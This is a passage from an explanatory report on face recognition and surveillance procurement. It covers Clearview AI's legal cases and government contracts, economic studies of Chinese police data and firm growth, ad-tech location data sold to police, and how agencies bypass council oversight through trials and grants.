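Publicity was probably the most valuable thing NTechLab got from MegaFace. In a 2016 announcement, the University of Washington named the firm alongside Google as a leader of the contest, which no start-up could have arranged for itself. But nobody has shown that the result influenced officials in Moscow. The city had three other suppliers, so it would almost certainly have had face recognition without MegaFace, and quite possibly without NTechLab.

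The MegaFace researchers had considered police use. Their paper mentions that face recognition had failed to find the Boston marathon bombing suspect, and the university's announcement gave the examples of police searching pictures from a subway platform for a fleeing criminal and a phone that should unlock only for its owner. The National Science Foundation, Intel, Samsung, Google and a university laboratory funded the work, and none of them is a security agency. MegaFace still only half fits the definition of neutral-purpose research, because the researchers foresaw the police use quite precisely. They expected police to search the platform for a criminal, though, rather than for a man with a cardboard figure.

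### How Clearview built its search

Hoan Ton-That, a programmer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to a New York mayor, started Clearview AI in 2017. Kashmir Hill described how they built it in the New York Times in January 2020. One engineer wrote a program that collected pictures of people from across the web, including Facebook, YouTube and the payment service Venmo, so the company did not need a city's cameras or a government's passport photographs. Another developed a face recognition method from academic papers. When her article appeared, the company had about three billion pictures.

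Clearview took most of its method from published research and got its photographs from the web. Its own contribution was to combine the two and sell the result. Google had the skill and the photographs years earlier. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built face recognition technology but withheld it.

An officer uploads a photograph, and Clearview returns links to web pages with similar faces. The officer then opens the links and looks for a name. This is one-to-many identification, even if a person makes the final decision. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) states that Clearview "does not perform identification or verification" and produces only leads for trained staff to check, but the same document says the purpose is to help identify missing people, victims and suspects.

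Clearview says its gallery has since grown to more than 60 billion images. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, searching a gallery of that size would produce about 60,000 false matches on average. Clearview must either use a far stricter threshold or show only the few closest faces, so the officer's check matters a great deal.

Clearview first spread outside the usual purchasing process, through free trials for individual officers, who recommended it to colleagues and asked their departments to pay for it. In 2021 BuzzFeed News reported that people at nearly 2,000 public agencies had used it, in some cases without their superiors' knowledge. Police chiefs and city councils can't set rules for a search tool if they don't know about it.

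### Fines and settlements

Regulators objected mainly to the collection of the photographs, which Clearview had made without asking the people in them.

| Place | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Australia | 2021 | regulators found the collection illegal but imposed no fine |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million fine |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million fine, still in dispute |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million fine |
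| France | 2022 | €20 million fine, and a further €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million fine |
| Illinois, United States | 2022 | settlement that restricts sales |
| United States, class action | 2025 | settlement worth 23 per cent of the company, about $52 million |

European regulators have struggled to enforce their heavy fines against Clearview, which has no office in the European Union. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it complained that earlier penalties had not changed the company's behaviour.

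A British tribunal overturned Clearview's fine in 2023. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal* explains that the tribunal considered the company's work outside data protection law because it served only foreign police and national security bodies. By that reasoning, a company could copy the face of everyone in Britain without breaking the law, as long as it sold the results only to foreign governments. The Upper Tribunal rejected this reasoning in October 2025. According to Slaughter and May's *London calling*, it treated Clearview's processing as separate from its customers', so the law applied to the company itself.

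The judges sent the question of whether the fine should stand back to the lower tribunal, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Clearview has permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal. Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was still arguing that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

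A 2008 Illinois law had more effect on what Clearview could sell. It requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face measurements. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop selling database access to most private businesses and individuals nationwide. It also agreed to stop offering free trials to police officers without their employers' approval, and to deny Illinois police access to the database for five years. Government agencies outside Illinois could remain customers.

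The people suing in the class action got a stake in Clearview because it couldn't afford a large cash payment. They will receive more if the company does well.

### Clearview in the US government

The settlements left Clearview free to sell to federal agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began in 2020 with a $224,000 contract to identify suspects in child exploitation cases. In September 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million that also covered assaults on its officers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*. Few people would object to the first purpose, but the second extends the searches to protesters who clash with immigration agents. This is a fairly clear case of function creep, though ICE stated the new purpose in the contract.

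In February 2026 Customs and Border Protection bought 15 one-year Clearview AI licences for $225,000. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reports that the licences went to the agency's National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence units, and that the agency had made smaller purchases for two stretches of the border in 2025. The contract mentions a privacy review but doesn't show whether one was completed. The agency may have completed one without publishing it, since such reviews are not normally public.

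US Army special forces also use Clearview, and their five-person licence from 2025 became a contract of up to four years in 2026. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem* quotes an Army memorandum that gives the need to identify "high-value targets" as a reason. The State Department has also moved to buy licences for 15 Colombian police users, according to Biometric Update's *State Department moves to buy Clearview AI licenses for Colombia police*.

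Some uses of police face search are hard to object to. Will (2026), in *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*, reported that the Interior Department announced plans in September 2026 to buy six Clearview accounts for cases of missing and murdered Indigenous people, human trafficking and crimes against children. The Bureau of Indian Affairs estimates that about 4,200 cases of missing and murdered Indigenous people remain unsolved. But the department's privacy document of January 2026 had already listed Clearview as in operation, so investigators had started using it months before the public notice.

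Clearview is also working on a prototype that could automatically research a matched person's background and associates (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*).

### How buyers and law shaped the two firms

NTechLab and Clearview started from similar ideas, and both tried private customers before they came to depend on governments. NTechLab's FindFace matched strangers to their social media profiles years before most Americans had heard of Clearview. Each firm's eventual product depended on what its buyers already had. Moscow had cameras and passport photographs, and needed software to connect them. An American detective with a picture of an unknown suspect often had no gallery that included the suspect, so Clearview's main attraction was its gallery.

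NTechLab's biggest customers were public authorities, and the Russian state also invested in the company. NTechLab had little legal reason to refuse these customers, because Russian rules made exceptions to the consent requirement for security and policing, and the Strasbourg ruling came too late to matter. In July 2023 the European Union imposed sanctions on NTechLab over arbitrary arrests in Moscow. The sanctions may have hurt its business abroad, but they did not reduce demand from the Kremlin.

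Clearview reached police through individual officers, at first without government backing. American law then closed off most of its private market but still allowed sales to government agencies. The Illinois settlement protected people from being looked up by a landlord or a former partner, but it also made Clearview more dependent on police and immigration agencies.

A deletion order would also affect the two companies differently. Clearview has to keep its gallery because customers pay to search it. NTechLab's software would still recognise people on Moscow's cameras even if the company deleted every photograph it had trained on.

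## 2013 to 2023: Chinese police contracts and the growth of face recognition firms

NTechLab needed its own training photographs before it could beat Google. Chinese face recognition firms had another possible source of pictures, the police forces that bought their products. A firm with a police contract could use video from street cameras to improve the software it also sold to shops and banks. Economists have used Chinese contract records to estimate how much this helped the firms, and their work is the best causal evidence on how customers who buy for surveillance shape an industry.

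### From a university laboratory to city contracts

SenseTime, one of the largest of these firms, grew out of the Multimedia Laboratory that the engineer Tang Xiao'ou set up at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. SenseTime (2020) described the laboratory's purpose as developing AI technology "to understand its potential". By that description, the research had a neutral purpose, but the company wrote this after the United States had blacklisted it over surveillance. In the South China Morning Post's *SenseTime parlays academic bona fides in facial recognition, image processing*, co-founder Wang Xiaogang recalled that on his first visit to the laboratory, in 2001, he watched a program turn his photograph into a portrait in the style of Monet or van Gogh.

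In 2014 Tang's group announced that its face recognition program, DeepID, had scored 99.15 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an academic test, beating Facebook's program. The score helped Tang and other members of the laboratory launch SenseTime the same year. The venture capital firm IDG soon invested, and the company later supplied Chinese police.

The first well-known uses of SenseTime's technology were commercial. TMTPost's *SenseTime, The Unsung Hero Behind Various Face Recognition Applications in China* describes the face effects the company provided for video apps. Perez's *Meet SenseTime, Hong Kong's first hi-tech unicorn that no one's heard of* names early customers and partners including China Mobile, the card network UnionPay, China Merchants Bank and the phone makers Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi. The article names no police force among them, but a young company may prefer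 to tell a newspaper about its commercial customers.

By 2021 city governments had become SenseTime's most important market. The Standard's *Testing time for SenseTime IPO* reported that "smart city" projects, which depend heavily on government clients, brought in more than 47 per cent of revenue in the first half of that year. Chinese media put the share from public security at about 30 per cent. Wang told the South China Morning Post that surveillance was not a focus of the business, and declined to give a breakdown. Both figures could be right, because smart city systems do more than watch people. SenseTime's 2021 share prospectus describes a city platform that also monitors fire hydrants, manhole covers, smoke and illegal parking. The platform was running in 119 cities by June 2021 and in 155 a year later, according to SenseTime's *Interim Report 2022* (2022).

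Megvii, its Beijing rival, took a similar path. Three graduates of Tsinghua University founded it in 2011, and an early customer was the company behind the payment app Alipay, which needed to verify users' identities. Megvii later built a "city governance" platform called Wanxiang. *Imagining machine vision* (de Seta and Shchetvina, 2023) describes a promotional video for the platform that shows surveillance feeds in a police control room, and street cameras that spot badly parked bicycles and warn people who drop litter.

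The Chinese state had created a market for machine vision before either firm did business with cities. Security projects had used the technology since at least the early 2000s, and the firms offered better software. De Seta and Shchetvina link the rise of companies such as Megvii to a national push in 2013 to buy security hardware.

### How police data could help a commercial product

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) starts with a simple model of a firm that makes face recognition software for both the government and private customers. Some of the firm's resources, such as an engineer's time, can serve only one product at a time. Data can serve both, because the firm can train a program on police video and use all or part of it in each product.

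A firm working for the police might use their video to train a program to follow a face from one street camera to the next. It could then sell a version to a retailer that wants to follow shoppers around a store and predict what they will buy. Even if the police never let the video leave their building, the firm could still benefit by keeping the trained program.

More police data improves the program behind both products, and the firm learns to store and manage large datasets, which helps with later work. But the police job takes up engineers, and the firm may rely on police data instead of collecting its own. The model can't predict whether the gains for commercial software outweigh the losses, so the economists had to measure them.

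### Comparing data-rich and data-scarce contracts

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman matched 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms to almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one contract. In 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

Nobody had recorded how much data each firm received, so the economists estimated this from the number of surveillance cameras. For each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, they added up the high-resolution cameras that the government had bought by the date of the contract and divided by the population. They classed police contracts from prefectures with more cameras per head than the median as data-rich, and the others as data-scarce. The first police contract was data-rich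 for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532.

The measure is cameras per resident because a dense network is more likely to film the same person several times, which makes its images more useful for training.

The researchers measured innovation by counting the new software and major upgrades that firms must register with a Chinese ministry. A text-classification program, trained on 13,000 products that people had labelled, sorted the software by intended customer. For instance, it classed a "visual recognition system for smart retail" as commercial and a system for monitoring main roads as government software. Products with no clear customer had their own category.

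Simply comparing a firm's output before and after a contract would be misleading, because successful firms both grow and win contracts. The economists used a triple-differences design, which combines three comparisons: before a contract with after it, firms that have won a first police contract with those that have yet to win one, and data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. The effect of the additional data is

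(growth after a data-rich contract) − (growth after a data-scarce contract).

The calculation measures each firm against its own earlier output and removes trends that all the firms share. Three years after the first police contract, it gives these increases in the number of products:

| | Commercial software | Government software |
|---|---|---|
| After a data-scarce contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| After a data-rich contract | 7.7 | 8.5 |
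| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |

A data-rich contract led to about two more commercial products over three years than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20 per cent on firms' pre-contract output. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.8 to 2.9 products, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The firms also made more government software, so police work did not crowd out their commercial work.

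Most of the growth also followed data-scarce contracts, so a police contract seems to bring large benefits even in places with few cameras. Firms with these contracts still received some data, so the difference of 1.9 products measures the benefit of more police data over less, and nobody knows how the firms would have done with none.

Software classed as "commercial" can still be used for surveillance, as when it follows identifiable shoppers around a store. Some of the additional products may have applied techniques from street cameras in shops.

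### Why data, and not money or connections?

A police contract also brings in money, improves a firm's reputation and introduces it to officials. Because every firm in the main comparison had won a police contract, these benefits can explain the result only if they were larger in places with more cameras. Beraja and colleagues tested several ways that might have happened.

- Better firms might have won the data-rich contracts. These firms were in fact older and had more capital, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. Allowing for age, capital, investment and earlier software made little difference to the result.
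- Data-rich contracts might have paid more or come from richer areas. The result held after the economists allowed for the value of the contract, the tasks it specified and local income.
- Winning the contract might have advertised the firm's quality. The effect also appeared among subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary, so customers had less to learn from a new one.
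- Political connections might have helped. The result survived when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts between firms and governments in their home province.

After data-rich contracts, firms also produced more software for storing and transmitting data, as one would expect if they were handling more of it. What they learned about handling data did not seem to explain all of their commercial gain, which suggests that the data or the programs trained on it helped directly.

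The economist Matilde Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, raised doubts about an earlier draft's use of cameras per person to measure how much data a contract provided. She imagined that Harbin, with 10.6 million people, had 100,000 cameras, and Daqing, with 2.9 million, had 50,000. Daqing's contracts would count as richer in data, with 17 cameras per thousand people against Harbin's 9, although Harbin's cameras would presumably film far more faces. The published paper addresses this fairly well, because using the total number of cameras instead gave similar results.

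It is harder to dismiss Bombardini's objection that police in areas with many cameras might be better at choosing firms that are about to grow. The firms followed similar trends before the contract, which makes this less likely, but a buyer with good judgment could still have spotted promise that had not yet shown up in a firm's output.

Bombardini also asked whether the Chinese government restricts what firms may do with contract data. SenseTime's Wang told the South China Morning Post that the company generally had no access to customers' data. Its prospectus describes a way to train programs on data that stays with the customer. Wang's statement could be consistent with the economists' explanation, because a firm can benefit from the trained program without having access to the data. But camera counts can't show which firms used police video in this way, and a contract that barred reuse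 of both the video and the program would prevent this benefit entirely.

The software measure has weaknesses. Registrations count the products a firm made but don't measure sales or quality. The classifier also identified the intended customer correctly in only 72 per cent of test cases. If it labelled some police software as commercial, part of the apparent benefit to commercial products would come from that error. The economists found much the same effect when they used stricter thresholds for calling a product commercial, so mislabelling probably doesn't explain the result.

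### Unrest and police purchases

The contract study doesn't show why police bought the software. They might have wanted it for dealing with traffic or burglary. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for a political motive by combining the contracts with data on 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. The data came from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

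Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, about 18 events, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters, which suggests that police were reacting to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

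Something else, such as rapid economic change, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists looked for unrest that they could attribute to the weather. They combined each of 18 weather measurements with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical method to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was one of the strongest predictors. They then tested whether purchases rose after the unrest that these conditions predicted.

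This method gave a larger estimate of the effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But it divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 divisions was 0.24. The lower figure is a safer guide, and it is close to the simpler estimate of 0.2.

This approach works only if the weather affects purchases solely through unrest. That assumption might fail if, for example, cities buy monitoring systems after floods, and the police contracts in the study include some from "smart city" offices. But weather by itself did not predict purchases, and controlling for local income and government revenue changed the results little, so the evidence that unrest led to purchases is fairly strong.

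### Did face recognition reduce unrest?

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest bought more face recognition. A direct comparison could therefore make the technology appear to cause protests. The economists instead looked at weather that usually leads to unrest and asked whether it had less effect where police had already bought a lot of the software.

In a prefecture with an average stock of police face recognition, an increase of one standard deviation in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about

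0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69.

The software therefore seems to have cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, but the estimate is imprecise. In the basic version, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Combining software with cameras was associated with a larger reduction, but cameras alone had no clear effect.

Two further tests make other explanations less likely. If the reason were that well-run local governments bought more technology and also had fewer protests, face recognition bought by public banks, schools and hospitals should have shown the same pattern, but it had no significant effect. Earlier unrest by itself also did not change how people responded to the weather, although it might have if a crackdown unrelated to the software had frightened them.

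Beraja told MIT News in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest". The caution is warranted because the software was not randomly assigned, and police who buy a lot of it may also change their tactics in ways procurement records don't capture. For example, a year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer people and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. This could be part of how the technology reduces unrest, or a sign of a wider reorganisation.

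News reports are also an imperfect record of protest in a country that censors its press. The economists found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive the authorities find them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the data would still miss a small protest that nobody reported.

### What the firms gained from political control

Firms also grew after selling to police in places where unrest had recently been above the median. Two years after a first contract of this kind, a firm had made about 10 more software products (49 per cent) than otherwise expected. About five of the extra products were commercial. Firms without contracts did not seem to be worse off.

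Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others that had sold to non-police agencies in places with similar unrest. The police suppliers still made about 10 more products. When they also controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant in a version that used unrest predicted from the weather. They argue that controlling for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, since money is one of the things a political contract provides. That is reasonable if the question is whether repression pays for innovation, but including the effect of money makes this study weaker evidence than the camera comparison for the importance of data.

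"AI-tocracy" describes a cycle in which police buy software to control unrest, the sales help firms improve it, and the better software helps the police. The paper does not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Both studies cover only China, which has a dense camera network and a government that could pressure companies in many other ways. They show that police demand can help a face recognition industry grow, but the effect could be much larger or smaller where courts restrict the use of police data or departments buy finished products from abroad.

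Police data can't explain how these firms began, since SenseTime's founders built DeepID before they had a company that could win contracts. Without police customers, China would still have had face recognition on phones and in payment apps, but the firms would probably have grown more slowly and worked less on searching street video.

### Exports

Firms whose first contract came from police after unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting their software than firms with non-police contracts in similar places. This estimate depends on few cases, because all the firms together made only 176 export deals.

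In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 surveillance AI deals made worldwide between 2008 and 2021. They started with the sources of a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, then searched company websites and news reports and checked each deal by hand. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215. Germany came second in the narrower category of smart city deals.

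Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies did not buy more when they had unrest. The economists found no such political pattern in American exports of surveillance AI, or in China's exports of other advanced technology such as robots.

The count includes sales to private companies as well as governments, and gives a small deal the same weight as a national camera network. American firms might also be less willing to announce sales to autocrats, although the pattern remained when the economists left out American exports. On average, mature democracies made about twice as many deals as other countries. The study is good evidence about who buys from China and when, but autocracies are not the only countries that import this technology.

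### Sanctions and what came after

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. The department accused them of a role in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the western region where Chinese authorities have detained and closely monitored Uyghurs and other Muslims. SenseTime denied the accusation. It sold its 51 per cent stake in the surveillance company Leon Technology and its 49 per cent stake in SenseNets, another surveillance company, which had helped to track more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang. MIT put a research partnership with SenseTime under review.

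The blacklisting also made it harder to raise money. Megvii was trying to list its shares in Hong Kong and gave the exchange a 600-page document to show that its ties to Xinjiang were minimal. According to Fortune (2021), the company said projects there had provided 1 per cent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. The listing committee was not convinced, and activists petitioned the exchange against the plan. Megvii let the application lapse in 2020, applied in Shanghai instead, and withdrew that application in 2024.

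SenseTime listed in Hong Kong in December 2021, after a short delay when the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. The ban did not affect its main market, since Chinese cities did not need American permission to buy Chinese software. The number of cities using its platform rose from 94 to 140 during 2021. But in the first half of 2022 its revenue fell by 14 per cent and it lost 3.2 billion yuan, more than twice its revenue.

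SenseTime has since changed its advertising, and possibly its products. It reported its first profit for the first half of 2026 and credited a strategy built on AI models, computing services and software agents. Its recent announcements are about office assistants, image generation and a tool for making short films. SenseTime doesn't say in them how many Chinese cities still run its cameras, which could keep operating whatever the company now advertises.

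## 2018 to 2026: how police and immigration agencies buy cameras, data and analysis

Police purchases helped China's face recognition firms grow. In the United States and Britain, a purchase can also give people outside the police a chance to object. A city council may have to vote on the money, rival firms may have to bid, or a judge may have to sign a warrant. But each check covers only certain purchases, and an agency can avoid them by accepting a free trial, adding to an existing contract, naming a single supplier, spending a grant, or buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to demand.

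### Phone location data from advertising

In June 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a record of someone's past movements from a phone company. The case concerned records that the government forces a company to hand over, so several agencies concluded that they could still buy similar records without a warrant from companies that had collected them for advertising.

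Apple and Google assign each phone an advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. When someone opens an app with advertising space, an auction decides which ad appears. The digital rights group EFF (2026) describes the steps:

1. The app asks an advertising company to fill the space.
2. The company sends a "bid request" to thousands of potential advertisers. It can include the phone's advertising ID and GPS coordinates, the name of the app, and guesses about the owner's interests.
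3. The recipients decide within milliseconds whether to bid.
4. The highest bidder shows its ad. The others can keep the data anyway, even if they never bid.

A data broker, a company that gathers and resells personal data, can join these auctions with no intention of advertising anything. Brokers also pay app developers to include tracking code that sends them a phone's location directly. Once a broker sorts the entries by advertising ID and time, they form a record of where one phone has been. Here is an invented example, with places instead of coordinates:

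| Advertising ID | Time | Place | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e… | Monday 02:10 | 14 Mill Lane | weather |
| 7c1e… | Monday 09:30 | county hospital | game |
| 7c1e… | Monday 18:45 | mosque | fitness |
| 7c1e… | Tuesday 01:55 | 14 Mill Lane | weather |

The record has no name in it, but probably only one or two people sleep at 14 Mill Lane and work at the hospital.

Police can also start with places and look for a phone. Suppose the data covers 500,000 phones in a region, and that 2,000 of them were near one burglary and 1,000 near another. If the two visits are independent, the expected number of phones near both by chance is

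2,000 × 1,000 / 500,000 = 4.

If visits are independent, adding a third burglary with 1,000 phones nearby lowers the number of phones expected near all three by chance to 0.008, so a phone near all three looks suspicious. But visits are often not independent. A bus driver whose route passes all three houses would show up too.

Police in Tucson, Arizona, used phone location records to investigate a series of thefts and burglaries, according to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The records led them to an apartment, the bar where their suspect worked, and his former girlfriend. They used Webloc, which the American company Penlink now sells as an add-on to Tangles, its tool for searching social media. A 2021 sales document advertised location records from 500 million devices worldwide.

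Penlink told Citizen Lab that its data comes from providers who get users' consent. In practice, this may mean that someone allowed a weather app to see their location, which is very different from agreeing to a police search. Citizen Lab could not establish where Webloc's current data comes from. Much of the location data sold for advertising is inaccurate, but this is a smaller problem for police than for advertisers, because police may need only one phone's record to be right.

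Many kinds of agency have bought Webloc. These are some of the purchases that Citizen Lab traced:

| Buyer | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Intelligence, United States | 2021–22 | not given |
| Texas Department of Public Safety | 2021–22 | $198,000, with other tools |
| National police, El Salvador | 2021–22 | $680,000, with other tools |
| Sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona | 2022–23 | about $90,000, with Tangles |
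| Dallas police | at least 2025 | $303,963 over three years, with Tangles |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | 2025–26 | up to $2.3 million, with Tangles |
| Hungarian domestic intelligence | since at least 2022 | not given |

From 2019 to 2021, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, tested the use of advertising data. In an internal document about the trial, described in 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, the agency acknowledged for the first time that some of its location data came from ad auctions.

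The auctions were designed for advertisers, not police. Advertisers wanted to recognise individual phones and know where they were, so the auctions had nearly everything needed for tracking people before any agency bought data from them. By the definition used here, much of this advertising was already surveillance. Police use of the data then expanded too. Tucson's police bought Webloc for sex trafficking investigations, with money from a state border security fund. They later used it to investigate the theft of a few thousand dollars' worth of cigarettes and to monitor protests when presidential candidates visited.

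### A marketing tool for ICE

Hootsuite, a Canadian company, makes software that businesses use to schedule social media posts and see what people are saying about their brands. In 2020 it cancelled a deal with ICE after its employees objected. By 2026 ICE had a new Hootsuite contract, which covers AI-powered monitoring of social media, visual recognition and analysis of past posts, according to *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026).

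These are ordinary marketing features. A drinks company might use them to find out who is complaining about it, whether complaints are rising and whether its logo appears in people's photographs. An immigration agency could use them to measure public opinion or find its critics. "Visual recognition" in marketing software often means recognising logos and objects, so the phrase is not evidence that ICE bought face recognition from Hootsuite.

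ICE's other purchases make the less innocent use plausible. Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) reported that ICE asked contractors in 2025 how they would monitor social media around the clock. ICE later sought real-time monitoring of nine platforms and a daily log of criticism, then hired the contractor Amivero under an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). An agency may want such a log to spot threats against its officers, but the log would also include much criticism that isn't threatening.

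Hootsuite's employees stopped the first deal only temporarily. A supplier's refusal lasts only as long as its management supports it, and the contract terms that AI developers now set have the same weakness.

### Free trials and spending thresholds

Flock Safety, a company founded in Georgia in 2017, sells number-plate cameras to police forces and homeowners' associations. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026) puts the company's network at more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each plate and records details such as the make, colour and any bumper stickers. Police can ask for an alert when a wanted car passes, or search past records for a plate or a description such as "red pick up truck". Each customer can let other agencies search its records.

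The cameras record everyone, so the records build up quickly. Schneier's *Flok License Plate Surveillance* describes a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, which has 176 Flock cameras. In the suit, Lee Schmidt, a retired veteran who was not wanted for anything, said the system had logged him 526 times between mid-February and early July.

Police often try cameras before buying them. In 2023 police in Flower Mound, Texas, proposed a 60-day, no-obligation trial at five locations, and the council put off a decision, according to Community Impact (2023). A trial costs little and lets officials test a supplier's promises. But once police have made arrests with the cameras, a council that decides against buying them has to take them away from the police.

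When police get technology for free, the arrangement sometimes never goes before the local council. Palantir supplied New Orleans police with free software for about six years, outside normal purchasing. Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* reports that the city ended the relationship in 2018 after The Verge revealed what it called a secret "predictive policing" programme, a description Palantir disputed. Clearview AI's free trials for individual officers bypassed councils in much the same way.

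Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, kept the city's Flock license plate readers running without council approval by keeping the price down. The city had put up 111 of the cameras in 2024 for an eight-month pilot. In May 2025 the council unanimously rejected a longer contract. By then the mayor's office had asked it to vote no because of public opposition. Johnston then approved a new contract for just under $500,000, the amount at which purchases need council approval. When it ran out in October, he extended it for five months at no cost, again without a vote. One councilwoman complained of decisions "made behind council's back", according to Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City’s Use of Flock License Plate Readers*.

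A price threshold is a poor test for surveillance because a free camera records as many people as an expensive one. It makes sense for office furniture, where the main risk is wasting money.

### Add-ons and single suppliers

An agency can also expand an existing contract. In April 2025 ICE did this to award Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing people to deport and tracking their cases. ICE made it a sole-source purchase, meaning it invited no other bids, on the grounds that no other firm could deliver in time. That may well be true, but partly because Palantir already ran ICE's case system.

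Cities can also come to rely on a single surveillance vendor through a series of separate purchases. In March, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body in California, warned the city council about three pending proposals for drones, fixed cameras and access to private video streams. Flock was the only vendor in each, and it already ran the city's plate readers. Approving all three would have made Flock the vendor for the police department's entire active surveillance system, which a council voting on each proposal separately could miss.

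Wood (2026), in *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*, reported that the Dallas police were buying more AI cameras equipped with face recognition, and that a police representative said the department had no plans to use it. The department may mean this, but a later police chief could start using the feature without buying any equipment. If new purchases were the only occasion for debate, the debate would happen before anyone planned to use face recognition, or not at all. A contract requiring the supplier to remove or disable the feature would be a firmer limit than a statement of intent.

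Vendors can also change what an installed camera is for. BusPatrol has put cameras on tens of thousands of American school buses. It now plans to scan the license plates of every vehicle the buses pass and let police search the records, according to *‘BusPatrol’ Put AI Cameras in Tens of Thousands of School Buses* (Cox, 2026).

Kansas City's transit authority signed a three-year contract in July 2025 that allowed a company to make face recognition profiles of bus riders. The contract barred both sides from announcing it without written consent. *While Cutting Buses for the Poor, KCATA Signed a Secret Deal* (Ryan S., 2026) reports that the contract stayed in force, with automatic renewal, while officials were describing the plan as stalled. The authority says the cameras never launched because state funding did not arrive, which would mean the project halted before the public had a chance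 to stop it.

### Grants that come with conditions

Grants let police buy equipment their own council hasn't paid for, and the funder can ask for something in return. High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA), a federal anti-drug programme from the 1980s, funds 33 regional operations across all 50 states. *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data* (Koebler, 2026) uses public records to show how the programme collects plate data from local cameras made by Flock, Axon and others. Federal, state and other local agencies can search this data on federal servers. Georgia lets cities run plate readers beside state roads only if they sign an agreement with the programme.

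A city that has switched off data sharing in its Flock account may therefore still be sending its records to federal agencies by another route. In *Are Police in Your Community Laundering License Plate Data*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) urges residents to ask about this before their city signs a camera contract. The programme has a real law enforcement purpose, since drug traffickers cross city and state lines. But the records cover every driver, and agencies can search them for reasons unrelated to drugs.

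### Britain's number-plate records

British police forces buy technology themselves or through national bodies, mostly without a city council vote. The Home Office, the interior ministry, pays for some trials. Britain's national number-plate network has more than 12,000 fixed cameras and almost 1,900 mobile ones, which record over 100 million vehicle locations a day. Police have mainly used it to get alerts when a known car passes, or to check whether a particular car was near a crime.

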